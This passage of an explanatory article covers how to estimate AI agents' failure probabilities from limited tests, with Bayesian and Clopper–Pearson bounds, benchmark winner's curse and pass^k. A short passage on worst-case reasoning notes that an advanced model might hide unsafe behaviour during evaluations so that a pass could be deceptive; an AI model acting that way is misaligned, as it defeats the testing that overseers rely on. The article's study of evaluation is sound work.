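# Estimating the reliability of AI systems from limited tests with conservative bounds

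## What a reliability claim says

Reliability assessment is the branch of engineering that estimates how often a system will fail, based on a limited number of tests or a limited period of use. Engineers developed its methods first for hardware, then for software in nuclear protection systems and aircraft controls. Researchers now apply them to image classifiers, self-driving cars and language models. The standard definition of reliability, which *Software Reliability Theory* takes from the American National Standards Institute (1991), is the probability that software runs without failure for a stated time in a stated environment. A conservative assessment seeks a lower bound on that probability instead of a best guess, so that any error understates the system's reliability.

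Suppose an AI agent, a language model that can act through software tools as well as answer questions, has handled 1,000 test tasks, and its testers saw no dangerous failure. Its owner now wants to give it 1,000 more tasks in real use. The observed success rate, here the share of past tasks with no dangerous failure seen, is 100%. The owner also needs a numerical estimate of the probability that the next 1,000 tasks will pass without a dangerous failure.

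### Task, failure and operational profile

A task is one occasion that requires the system to act. Engineers call this a demand. A reactor's protection system, for instance, faces a demand only when the reactor enters a potentially dangerous state. For systems that run continuously, such as flight controls, engineers count failures per hour rather than per demand.

It is less obvious where a task begins and ends with a language model. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, treat a sequence of related prompts with a single goal as one task, and start each task in a fresh session. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, uses the example of a customer-support service, where a task starts with a new billing dispute and ends when the customer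 gets an adequate answer, gives up, reaches a human or hits a limit on the length of the conversation. The assessor has to decide beforehand whether a handover to a human counts as success. For an agent, the task may be a whole run of actions. Zhao would count unacceptable side effects during the run even when the final response looks correct, so an agent that deleted the wrong folder would fail even if its final report were flawless.

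A failure occurs when the system does not provide the service that its users require. In traditional software, a written specification defines this service. Language models have no such specification, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out, so evaluators instead count factual errors or departures from a human expert's answer as failures. A claim about failure therefore has to specify which failures it covers. In Zhao's billing service, the severe ones might include materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account details and a false report that the dispute is over. Awkward phrasing belongs in another class. The running example counts only failures that the assessor has listed in advance as dangerous.

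Testing also requires a procedure for judging each outcome, which engineers call the oracle. It may be a set of automatic checks, a human reviewer or another language model. Human reviewers disagree, and model judges can be biased towards longer answers or answers in their own style. Strictly, "no dangerous failure in 1,000 tests" means that the oracle flagged none. An oracle that catches only half of the dangerous failures makes the agent's rate of dangerous failure look half as high as it is, and running more tests with the same oracle does not correct the error.

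The operational profile is the probability distribution of the tasks a system is given in use and the conditions it runs under. Different users have different profiles, so the same system can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another.

With these pieces in place, the failure probability p is the chance that the system fails on a task drawn at random from its use. Engineers write "probability of failure on demand", or pfd. For a fixed program it is a sum over all possible tasks x:

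p = Σ P(x) · F(x)

Here P(x) is the frequency of task x in use, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. Suppose the agent fails whenever a customer asks it to close an account with a refund pending, and never otherwise. If one in 1,000 of its tasks is such a request, p is 0.001. At a firm where these requests are ten times as common, p is 0.01.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request may succeed on one run and fail on another. F(x) is then replaced by a probability of failure q(x), between 0 and 1, and p becomes Σ P(x) · q(x). Users also phrase one request in many ways, and Zhao stresses that equivalent phrasings can get different answers, so q(x) has to average over phrasings too, unless the profile already lists them as separate tasks. This randomness affects testing, because a fixed program that passes on some input will pass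 on it every time it starts from the same state, while an agent that fails a task once in fifty tries will still pass a single test of it 98% of the time.

### Why a fixed program needs probabilities

*Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) reports that people new to the subject often ask why anyone should describe a fixed program by probabilities. A program does not wear out. It fails only if it contains faults, and any circumstances that made it fail once will make it fail again. Engineers call such failures systematic, to distinguish them from random hardware breakdowns.

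Littlewood and Strigini argue that uncertainty about when a program will fail comes from what the assessor does not know. Nobody has a list of the inputs that users will send next or of the inputs that make the program fail, since developers who had the second list could repair the program. A failure occurs when an unforeseen input triggers an unknown fault, and the assessor can at best say how likely that is. The random output of a language model adds uncertainty that would remain even if the assessor had both lists.

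Littlewood (2005), in *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems*, mentions fuzzy logic and Dempster–Shafer theory as other ways to represent uncertainty, but prefers probability because its mathematics is well understood and risk analyses already use it. He concedes that probabilities can be very hard to estimate, but doubts that the numbers the alternatives require are any easier.

### From one task to a thousand

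The owner of the agent cares about 1,000 tasks, not one. Reliability over t tasks is the probability of no failure in the next t tasks. If the assessor knows p, and if the outcome of one task has no bearing on the outcome of another (an assumption that an agent with memory can break), it is

R(t) = (1 − p)^t

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define the reliability of a language model in this way, as the chance of getting through a stated number of future tasks without failure; the failure probability is what remains when t is 1, that is, 1 − R(1). The exponent makes a large difference:

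| Failure probability p | No failure in the next task | No failure in the next 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00004 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.37 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.90 |
| 0.00001 | 0.99999 | 0.99 |

An agent with a failure probability p of one in 1,000 has a 63% chance of at least one dangerous failure in the next 1,000 tasks. It would also have had a 37% chance of passing the test without a failure, so the clean record in the example does not rule out that value of p. For comparison, Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of one in 10,000 for some nuclear protection systems.

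Reliability falls as p rises, so an upper bound on p gives a lower bound on reliability. If p is at most 0.0001, then reliability over 1,000 tasks is at least 0.90 under the same assumption.

### Accuracy, safety and security

The most familiar figure in machine learning is accuracy, the share of correct answers on a fixed dataset. A classifier that labels 990 of 1,000 test images correctly has an accuracy of 99%, even if its users never send it similar images. Even if the dataset matched real use perfectly and the error probability p were exactly 0.01, the classifier would have almost no chance of labelling the next 1,000 images without a mistake.

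Safety concerns harm, so it can differ from reliability. An agent that stops and calls a person whenever it is in doubt might leave a third of its tasks unfinished without hurting anyone, which makes it unreliable but, in that respect, safe. Another agent might complete 99,999 tasks out of 100,000 and wipe a hospital's records in the remaining one, and most people would call it reliable but unsafe. The running example counts only dangerous failures, which brings reliability closer to safety. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues observe that safety and reliability call for the same statistics when every failure counted is catastrophic. Zhao still asks for an analysis of the possible harms, who is exposed to them and what safeguards protect those people before anyone makes a claim about safety.

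A low failure probability p is no evidence that the agent would withstand attackers, because p is an average over the operational profile and attackers can pick their inputs after studying the defences. Suppose that one odd string of text makes the agent reveal passwords, and that ordinary users type this string once in a billion tasks. The string adds only a billionth to p, but an attacker who has found it will send it every time.

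### Tests that look for faults and tests that estimate p

What the 1,000 clean tests show about p depends on why the testers chose those tasks. Testers who want to repair a system look for failures where they expect to find them, in hard cases, strange cases and cases that broke the previous version. Zhao calls this debug testing. In acceptance testing, testers treat the system as if it were already in use and check whether the evidence supports a stated claim about its failures. Zhao compares debug testing to driving lessons, in which the instructor has the learner repeat difficult manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to the driving test, in which the examiner follows a set protocol to reach a decision. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), safety-critical software must typically complete a preset number of randomly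 chosen tasks without a failure to be accepted. The running example is a test of this kind if the testers drew the tasks from the operational profile. If they took them from a public benchmark of difficult problems, the exercise is closer to debug testing, and the success rate alone does not establish how often the agent will fail for its owner.

Debug tests can still help to estimate p if the assessor knows how the testers chose them. Suppose the testers suspect that the system fails on refund disputes, so they run 500 of their 1,000 tests on them and find 10 failures there and none in the other 500. The raw failure rate is 1%. If refund disputes make up only 1% of real use, and the tests of each kind resemble the real tasks of that kind, the estimate of p is 0.01 × 10/500, or 0.0002, which is one-fiftieth of the raw rate.

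The number of faults in a system is a poor measure of its reliability, because some faults cause failures more often than others. A fault is a defect in the system, whereas a failure is an event in its use. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield give the failure rate of a fault as the total probability of all the inputs that trigger it. A fault that only rare inputs trigger therefore has little effect on reliability, but a single fault on a common path can make the system unreliable.

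The classic evidence comes from Edward Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, published in 1984. According to Zhao, about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that each caused a failure on average once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. Those years are added up over many installations, so with 5,000 machines running, one such fault causes a failure somewhere about once a year. In an illustrative calculation by Zhao, removing 100 of these faults lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much.

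Later writers disagree on the share of 5,000-year faults. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, gives a third, but of the customers' reports from 1975 to 1980 rather than of the faults, while Littlewood gives more than 60%. Hatton (2001), in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure*, says that a third of the faults practically never caused a failure and that only around 2% caused most of the failures Adams observed. On any of these figures, a long list of repaired faults is weak evidence of a reliable program. An AI developer's list of repaired misbehaviours is similarly weak evidence of reliability unless it includes an estimate of how often users would have met each one.

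### Prior, posterior and confidence

Nobody can observe p directly, but an assessor can hold beliefs about it and use Bayesian inference to revise them in response to evidence. The prior is the set of probabilities the assessor assigns to the possible values of p before seeing the tests, based on, for example, the agent's design or experience with similar systems. The posterior is the revised set of probabilities after the tests.

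In a simplified version of the running example, an assessor thinks that p is either 0.0001 or 0.001 and gives each value a probability of one half. An agent with the lower value passes 1,000 independent tests with probability 0.905, and an agent with the higher value does so with probability 0.368. After the agent passes all 1,000 tests, the assessor multiplies each of these probabilities by its prior and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives 0.71 for the lower value of p and 0.29 for the higher. Averaging 0.905 and 0.368 with these weights gives a 75% chance that the next 1,000 tasks pass without a dangerous failure. A more sceptical colleague, who gave the lower value a prior probability of only 0.1, correctly calculates from the same test results a probability of 0.21 for that value and a 48% chance that the next 1,000 tasks pass.

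A reliability claim therefore needs both a bound on p and the confidence that the bound holds. After the tests, our first assessor is 71% confident that p is at most 0.0001. Statisticians who prefer not to use a prior compute a confidence bound instead. This is a limit on p produced by a rule that would be right in a stated share of repeated test campaigns, such as 95%. The owner of Zhao's billing service accepts it only if the 95% upper bound on the probability of a severe failure is below 2.5%. In Zhao's invented results, the best estimate is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%. The owner should not accept the service on that evidence, although its true probability of severe failure may well be below 2.5%.

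## Whether averages of past results overstate safety

The owner of the agent in the running example has one obvious figure to go by, the observed success rate of 100%. Critics who say that averages overstate safety usually mean this kind of average, the share of past tasks that succeeded. Another kind is the mean of p, written m from here on. An assessor who is unsure of p can calculate m by multiplying each possible value of p by its probability and adding the products. The assessor in the previous section, who ended with a probability of 0.71 that p is 0.0001 and 0.29 that it is 0.001, has a mean of 0.00036.

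The observed success rate describes the tests, while m summarises the assessor's beliefs about p. The observed rate tends to overstate the chance of long failure-free service. *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand* (Strigini and Wright, 2014) proved that using m as if it were the true value of p understates that chance.

### A clean record taken at face value

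If the owner puts the observed failure rate of zero into the formula R(t) = (1 − p)^t, the forecast is no failures over the next 1,000 tasks, or even the next billion. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes the same problem in repeated runs of a single task. When an agent succeeds in 20 runs out of 20, the usual estimate of the standard error is zero, which looks like certainty. But an agent with a success rate of only 95% would have a 36% chance of succeeding in all 20 runs.

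Over many repetitions of the tests, the observed failure rate averages out at the true rate, p, but forecasts of a long run based on it are too optimistic on average. Suppose that p is 0.001, so that the true chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure is 37%, and that many assessors each run 1,000 tests. About 37% of them see no failure and forecast 100%. Another 37% see one failure and forecast 37%, and 18% see two and forecast 14%. The average forecast across all assessors is 53%, because good luck raises a forecast by more than bad luck lowers it. Milletarì and Kundu show that this upward bias occurs for any run of more than one task, unless the system always succeeds or always fails.

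### Picking the best scorer

Testing several agents and keeping the one with the fewest failures adds another distortion. If ten agents each fail on 2% of tasks and each is tested on 200 tasks, each should fail about four times. But some do better by luck, and the best of the ten shows only 1.3 failures on average, a rate of about 0.65%. In about one comparison out of six, it shows none. On the next 200 tasks, it should fail about four times, like the other nine. Economists call this effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the value of the prize.

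The same could have happened in the running example if the owner had other candidates. An agent with a p of 0.002 has only a 14% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, but if ten such agents take the tests, the chance that at least one passes them all is 77%.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the winner's curse on 14 public benchmarks for language models and agents. Their correction lowers the top score by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, they compared 173 entries. Two tied for first at 79.2%, of which an estimated 0.9 points was luck. The benchmark's top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

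The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on fresh tasks and count only the new results. A tester with a fixed set of tasks can choose the winner on one half and score it on the other. Xu and colleagues avoid giving up half the tasks by using a bootstrap, which simulates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the original one. They draw a smaller set of tasks at random from the benchmark, rank all the entries on it, and measure how far the winner's score on that set exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They average this excess over 5,000 draws and scale it down to account for the full benchmark's larger size. The draws have to be smaller than the benchmark because the ordinary bootstrap is unreliable when entries are nearly tied. In a check with split task sets, the correction reduced the average error of the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 percentage points.

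The inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. Keeping the tasks secret stops developers from tuning their systems to them but doesn't reduce the effect of luck. Xu and colleagues therefore want leaderboards to publish a range of plausible ranks for each entry. With these ranges, the leading group on SWE-bench Verified has 13 entries, and there isn't enough data to rank them against each other. Other statisticians use shrinkage, which pulls every score towards the group average, or selective inference, which calculates probabilities given that this particular entry won.

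Sample splitting can fail to prevent overstated results. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, a 2026 paper, constructs an example in which a planner splits the data and uses a fitted model to choose the best treatment, but the promised benefit is not real. The chosen treatment lies where data are sparse and the model is most wrong. An owner who chose an agent by its predicted score on untested kinds of task would run a similar risk.

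### Small probabilities over long use

A success rate doesn't account for how many tasks the agent will perform, and even a small probability p of dangerous failure per task adds up over many tasks. If p is 0.001, the agent is more likely than not to have failed by its 693rd task. A firm that gives it 1,000 tasks a day should expect about one dangerous failure a day.

If each task fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in t tasks is at most t × p. A p below one in 100 million is enough to keep that chance below 1% over a million tasks, but a much larger p is not. Civil aviation also bases its safety requirement on the whole period of use. Its rules require that no catastrophic failure be expected in the entire service life of all aircraft of one type, which Strigini and Wright report translates into a failure rate of about one in a billion per flight hour.

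### The case for looking at the worst outcomes

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that mainstream AI research aims for good average performance, whereas safety research has to bound the worst outcomes. Losses may be fat-tailed, meaning that a few rare events account for much of the total harm, in which case average performance is the wrong measure. Navaie considers the 0.1% of cases that failed more informative than a score of 99.9%, because a safety claim has to rule out those failures. Some of the risk also comes from adversaries, which can include the model itself as well as attackers. An advanced model might hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation, so even a pass could be a sign of deception.

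If one task in 10,000 causes a loss of $1 million and the others cause none, the expected loss is $100 per task. But 1,000 tests will miss the costly event about 90% of the time, and the observed average loss will then be zero.

The objection is sound for an observed average of scores or losses. It is weaker when p covers only dangerous failures, because 999 good answers then cannot offset one wiped database. The assessor may still need a separate p for each level of harm, since a single p would count a lost file the same as a lost life. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, no average of test results can reveal the difference. The section on tests that differ from real use covers that problem.

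Worst-case reasoning also needs probabilities. Strigini and Wright point out that nobody can fully exclude a very high p for a complex system. The first Ariane 5 rocket, for example, had a design fault that was certain to destroy it on its maiden flight. An assessor who always assumed the worst possible p would have to reject every complex system, including the good ones. Even the aviation standard that Navaie presents as a model of rigour, though not as a numerical target for AI, is a limit on the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

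### Why the mean of p understates survival

The assessor in the previous section calculated reliability by averaging (1 − p)^t over the possible values of p. Many engineers take a shortcut and put the mean into the formula instead. Strigini and Wright give the limits of the resulting error. For any distribution of p with mean m, and any number of tasks t,

(1 − m)^t ≤ average of (1 − p)^t ≤ 1 − m

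The lower limit follows from the shape of the curve (1 − p)^t. As p goes from 0 to 1, the curve falls from 1 to 0, steeply at first and then ever more gently. Its second derivative, t(t − 1)(1 − p)^(t − 2), is never negative for t of 2 or more, so the curve is convex, and a convex curve never passes below any of its tangents. The tangent at p = m gives, for every p,

(1 − p)^t ≥ (1 − m)^t − t(1 − m)^(t − 1) · (p − m)

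When we average both sides over the assessor's probabilities, the last term disappears because the average of p − m is zero, leaving only (1 − m)^t on the right. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. For t = 1 the two sides are equal.

The upper limit on the average of (1 − p)^t is 1 − m. Since 1 − p is at most 1, multiplying it by itself cannot make it larger, so (1 − p)^t is at most 1 − p, and the average of 1 − p is 1 − m.

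Neither limit can be tightened without more information about the distribution. Reliability equals (1 − m)^t if the assessor is certain that p is m. It equals 1 − m if the system either never fails, with probability 1 − m, or always fails, with probability m.

The gap exists because a single failure ends a failure-free run. Some possible values of p are higher than m and others are lower. A system with a very high p would fail many times, but only its first failure counts, so it lowers the average chance of a failure-free run by less than its p would suggest. For the assessor with a mean of 0.00036, the shortcut gives a 70% chance that the next 1,000 tasks pass without a dangerous failure, while the full calculation gives 75%.

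The error can be far larger. Strigini and Wright compare two systems over 1,000 tasks. The first has a mean probability of failure per task of 0.0001, with almost no spread around it, and survives all 1,000 tasks with probability 0.905. The second has a mean of 0.01, but nearly all of the probability is on values close to 0 and the small remainder is on values close to 1. It survives with probability close to 0.99. Its mean is 100 times higher, yet it is almost ten times less likely to fail during the 1,000 tasks. Which system is more reliable depends on the number of tasks. The second is 100 times as likely to fail on the first task, but the two have about the same probability of surviving 100 tasks. This agrees with Strigini and Wright's approximate rule that the lower mean guarantees higher reliability only until the number of tasks reaches the ratio of the two means.

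An agent might resemble the system with the wide spread if its installation either works perfectly or is broken and makes every task fail. A single successful test would then show that the installation works. At the other extreme, an assessor who is certain that p equals m learns nothing about p from any number of tests. To learn from a clean record, an assessor therefore needs beliefs about p beyond its mean, though not necessarily a full prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, covered in a later section, is designed for such partial beliefs.

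Strigini and Wright also prove that moving probability outwards from the middle of a distribution, while keeping the mean fixed, raises the reliability for every t greater than 1. According to a nuclear risk assessment handbook they quote, analysts often assign a larger variance than the data justify in order to be conservative. If the mean stays the same, the extra variance can instead lead to a forecast of fewer accidents. In this respect, an overconfident expert with the right mean is safer than one who exaggerates the uncertainty. Variance alone does not determine the effect, because two distributions with the same mean and variance can give different reliabilities. After failure-free tests, a wider prior often leads to a higher reliability, but not always.

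### The running example in three forecasts

Suppose that, before the tests, the assessor regarded all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This is the uniform prior, which serves here only for its simple arithmetic; the section on partial beliefs deals with the choice of prior. After n tests without a failure, the posterior density of p is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, and its mean is 1/(n + 2), or 1/1,002 in the example. Used as the true value of p, this mean gives a 37% chance that the next 1,000 tasks pass without a dangerous failure. The full posterior gives

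(n + 1)/(n + t + 1) = 1,001/2,001 = 0.50

The observed success rate gives 100%. The three forecasts start out close together and separate as the period of use grows:

| Next tasks | From the observed rate | From the mean of p | From the full posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.905 | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.00005 | 0.09 |

The mean of p gives the exact reliability for a single task, but for 10,000 tasks it gives a reliability about 2,000 times too low. This error is cautious, but Strigini and Wright warn that it can lead people to discard systems that are quite safe. The section on decisions covers whether the owner should act on a mean or a bound.

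### Repeated runs of the same task

The same inequality applies to pass^k, a popular measure of agents that comes from τ-bench, a benchmark of tool-using agents. Because an agent's output is partly random, evaluators often run it several times on each task. pass^k is the probability that all k runs of a task succeed, while the more lenient pass@k is the probability that at least one does. If the agent succeeds on a task with probability s, and the runs are independent, pass^k for that task is s^k. The benchmark's overall pass^k is the average of s^k over its tasks.

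Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of all runs. If it succeeds 90% of the time on every task, its chance of solving a randomly chosen task eight times in a row is 0.9^8, or 43%, the lowest possible value. The chance is highest, at 90%, if the agent always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth. Evaluators can tell these cases apart only by repeating tasks, but according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only the average success rate, often from a single run.

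Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran language models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. The results lie far from the lower limit:

| Model | Average success | Average raised to the 20th power | Reported pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 0.03% | 47.53% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 0.002% | 46.89% |
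| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 0.001% | 17.60% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average success rate, but GPT-6 Astra is more than twice as likely to succeed 20 times in a row (pass^20) because its failures are concentrated on certain tasks, while Kimi-K3's are spread over many. GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth by average success and second by pass^20. The reported pass^20 values are probably somewhat too high, because Li and colleagues raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes in 20 runs still contributes 0.36.

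On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical work, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equaled its pass@3, the highest value possible. The model therefore either succeeded in all three attempts at a task or failed in all three. Three attempts are too few to show that this pattern would last.

Pass^k can be estimated without the upward bias by taking all possible groups of k runs from the n observed and calculating the share that contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (2026) applies this method to an agent with 8 successes in 10 runs and obtains a pass^8 of 2.2%, because only one of the 45 possible groups of eight is free of failures. Raising 0.8 to the eighth power gives 17%. The method is right on average over many repetitions, but its estimates vary widely with only ten runs. Nine successes would have given 20%, and ten would have given 100%. The method also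 requires that earlier attempts leave the agent's surroundings unchanged, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes. This requirement fails if, for example, an earlier attempt has already issued a refund.

*AgentWorld* interprets its 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. However, pass^k measures success on one task repeated k times, and eight users usually bring eight different tasks. If each user's task is drawn independently from the operational profile, an agent with an average success rate of 90% serves all eight well with probability 43%, however its failures are distributed over the tasks. For a single user who brings the same task eight times, the probability would be 90% if the agent always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. The section on tests that differ from real use returns to averages over different users.

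This distinction matters for the 1,000 future tasks in the running example, which are also fresh draws. It does not help the owner that some tasks are easy for the agent and others hard, because p already includes that variation. The full posterior gives 50% instead of 37% only because the assessor does not know p, which is the same for all 1,000 tasks.

### Where the lower limit fails

Both the forecast and its lower limit are calculated from the assessor's beliefs, so the limit does not protect against errors in those beliefs. An assessor whose mean for p is 0.0001 forecasts a reliability of at least 90% over 1,000 tasks, but if the agent's true p is 0.001, its reliability is 37%. The mean may be too low because the prior was too favourable, or because the tests were easier than the tasks the agent will meet in use. The proof also assumes that task outcomes are independent once p is fixed.

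Multiplying the mean failure probabilities of a system's components can overstate safety when the components tend to be unreliable together. Suppose that a monitor checks the agent's actions, and that harm occurs only if both fail on the same task. The assessor thinks it equally likely that both have a failure probability of 0.02 or that both have a failure probability of 0, perhaps because they share a base model and would share its weaknesses. Each then has a mean of 0.01. Multiplying the two means gives a failure probability of 0.0001 for the whole system, and a reliability of 0.905 over 1,000 tasks. The correct reliability is 0.835, even if the two fail independently once their probabilities are fixed. The assessor can restore the lower limit by using the mean failure probability of the whole system, which is 0.0002 and gives a reliability of 0.819.

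Strigini and Wright show that for two such parallel components, the limit based on separate means is guaranteed to hold only if the system is very unreliable, with no chance that its reliability is much above 0.6. For components that must all work, the limit holds if the assessor's uncertainty about each component is independent of the uncertainty about the others.

The limit also applies only to the probability of no failures. If the agent stays in service after a failure, the owner may care more about the number of failures, and the expected number in t tasks is t × m, whatever the spread. In the comparison above, the system with a mean of 0.01 has ten expected failures in 1,000 tasks, while the one with a mean of 0.0001 has 0.1. The first system's advantage holds only if someone withdraws it after its first failure.

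Using the mean of p can overstate or understate the chance of exceeding a tolerated number of failures. Suppose the owner can tolerate one failure in 1,000 tasks but not two. If p is known to be 0.0001, the chance of two or more failures is 0.47%. If p is equally likely to be 0 or 0.0002, its mean is still 0.0001, but the chance rises to 0.88%.

It is therefore fair to say that the observed success rate overstates safety when used to forecast long failure-free service, especially if the record is clean or the owner chose the system for its score. The mean of p, if sound, does not overstate the chance that a single system will avoid every failure. It can overstate safety when the assessor combines the means of separate components, or when the owner can tolerate one failure but not several.

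## Confidence bounds from test counts alone

Every forecast in the previous section except the observed rate required a prior. An assessor can compute a confidence bound without one, using only the number of tests and failures. The calculation assumes that each test is an independent draw from the operational profile and that the oracle judges every outcome correctly.

### The bound after a clean record

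The chance of passing n tests in a row, (1 − p)^n, falls as p rises. The assessor looks for the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The 95% upper bound is the failure probability p at which a clean record would be exactly 5% likely. The assessor rules out all larger values of p because they would make the record less likely than that. For the 1,000 clean tests in the running example, the bound is 0.00299, or about 0.3%.

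Taking logarithms of the equation gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works well even for short tests. After 20 runs without a failure, it gives a bound of 15%, and the exact bound is 13.9%. The numerator is 3 for 95% confidence, 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%, so going from 95% to 99% confidence takes about 50% more tests for the same bound.

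Putting the bound into the formula for R(t) gives a reliability of at least 0.05^(t/n), which is 97% for the next 10 tasks, 74% for the next 100 and 5% for the next 1,000. This minimum is always 5% when the period of use is as long as the test. The uniform prior forecast 50% for the same 1,000 tasks because it averages over all values of p, while the bound uses the worst value that the tests have not ruled out. An owner who wants 95% confidence in a reliability of at least 90% over the next 1,000 tasks needs about 28,400 clean tests.

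### When some tests fail

The same reasoning applies after k failures in n tests. The assessor finds the p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests fail. This is the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound after the statisticians who published it in 1934. With k = 0, it reduces to the formula for a clean record. One failure in 1,000 tests gives a bound of 0.47%, and two give 0.63%.

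Many software packages report a two-sided 95% interval instead, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For 1,000 tests with no failures, the upper end of that interval is 0.37%, so a reader should check which kind a report uses.

Testers can also fix a target for p and work out how many tests they need to support it at 95% confidence:

| Target p | Tests needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
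|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 474,385 | 629,578 |

A plan that tolerates one or two failures needs more tests but rejects fewer good agents. Suppose the target is 0.001 and the agent's true p is 0.0002, five times better than required. The agent has a 55% chance of passing under the plan that allows no failures in 2,995 tests, 75% under the plan that allows one in 4,742, and 87% under the plan that allows two in 6,294. An agent with a p of exactly 0.001 has a 5% chance under all three plans.

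### What 95% confidence means

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain what 95% confidence means for a bound computed from a test with no failures. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a test of that length would have had at most a 5% chance of showing no failures. Over many test campaigns, an assessor who always computes the bound this way will set it too low at most 5% of the time.

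In a particular case, however, the probability that p lies below the bound can differ from 95%. Suppose that 99 of every 100 agents on the market have a p of 0.005 and the other has a p of 0.0001. An assessor tests them all on 1,000 tasks each. The bound is too low for about 4% of the agents, which is within the 5% that the method allows. But among the agents with no failures, 42% have a p of 0.005, well above their bound of 0.003. Good agents are so rare in this market that many of the agents with no failures are bad ones that were lucky.

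Bayesian assessors also use the word "confidence", but they mean the posterior probability that p is below a limit. Zhao and colleagues stress that the two meanings are radically different, although people base decisions on both. With a uniform prior, the two give almost the same number: after 1,000 clean tests, the posterior probability that p is below 0.299% is 95.0%. But a uniform prior is a strange belief to hold about a product that someone is thinking of releasing, because it gives the agent only a 1% chance of failing on fewer than one task in 100.

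The 95% also covers only the luck of the draw, not a faulty oracle or unrepresentative test tasks.

### Error bars near zero failures

Reports on language models usually show error bars based on the normal distribution. If f is the observed failure rate in n tests, the standard error is √(f(1 − f)/n), and the 95% bars extend 1.96 standard errors to either side of f. The bars have zero width when f is zero. After one failure in 1,000 tests, they run from −0.10% to 0.30%. The lower end is impossible because a failure rate can't be negative, and the upper end is too low, since the exact two-sided interval reaches 0.56%.

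The normal approximation fails when failures are rare because the normal curve is symmetrical, whereas the count of failures is skewed and cannot go below zero. The standard error is also computed from that count, so a tester who happens to see few failures gets both a low estimate and a narrow interval. If p is 0.001, 37% of testers will see no failures in 1,000 tasks and report a 95% upper bound of zero, although at most 5% should report a bound that is too low. The approximation works better when failures are common. With 100 failures in 1,000 tasks, the normal and exact upper bounds differ by less than 0.2 percentage points.

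Repeated runs cause a different error. Milletarì and Kundu separate two sources of uncertainty in a benchmark average: the luck of each run, and the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average is

(variance of success between tasks)/M + (average variance within a task)/(N · M)

Extra runs shrink only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, nearly three times too small. Milletarì and Kundu add that the right error bar depends on the claim. For a claim about this benchmark alone, more runs can make the uncertainty arbitrarily small, but for a claim about the wider population of tasks, some uncertainty remains that only more tasks can reduce.

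They do not always follow their own caution about extreme results. To count the tasks on which a retrained model differs from the original, they use normal intervals, which assign zero error to a model that failed every run. With 20 runs of each model, this method would count four successes against none as a significant change. But if two equally good models had four successes between them, all four would come from the same model about 11% of the time.

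The 1,000 tests in the running example must be 1,000 separately drawn tasks. If they were 50 tasks run 20 times each, the safe bound would be 5.8%, the bound for 50 tests. This is because the agent might always succeed on some tasks and always fail on others, in which case the repeats would add no information about p. The section on dependent tests covers this problem further.

### A study of repeated prompts

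*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) repeated the same prompts up to 100 times to measure how often language models fail on them. The method is named after accelerated stress tests in electronics, in which engineers use heat or vibration to bring out faults sooner. In Broadwater's version, the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, takes the place of heat.

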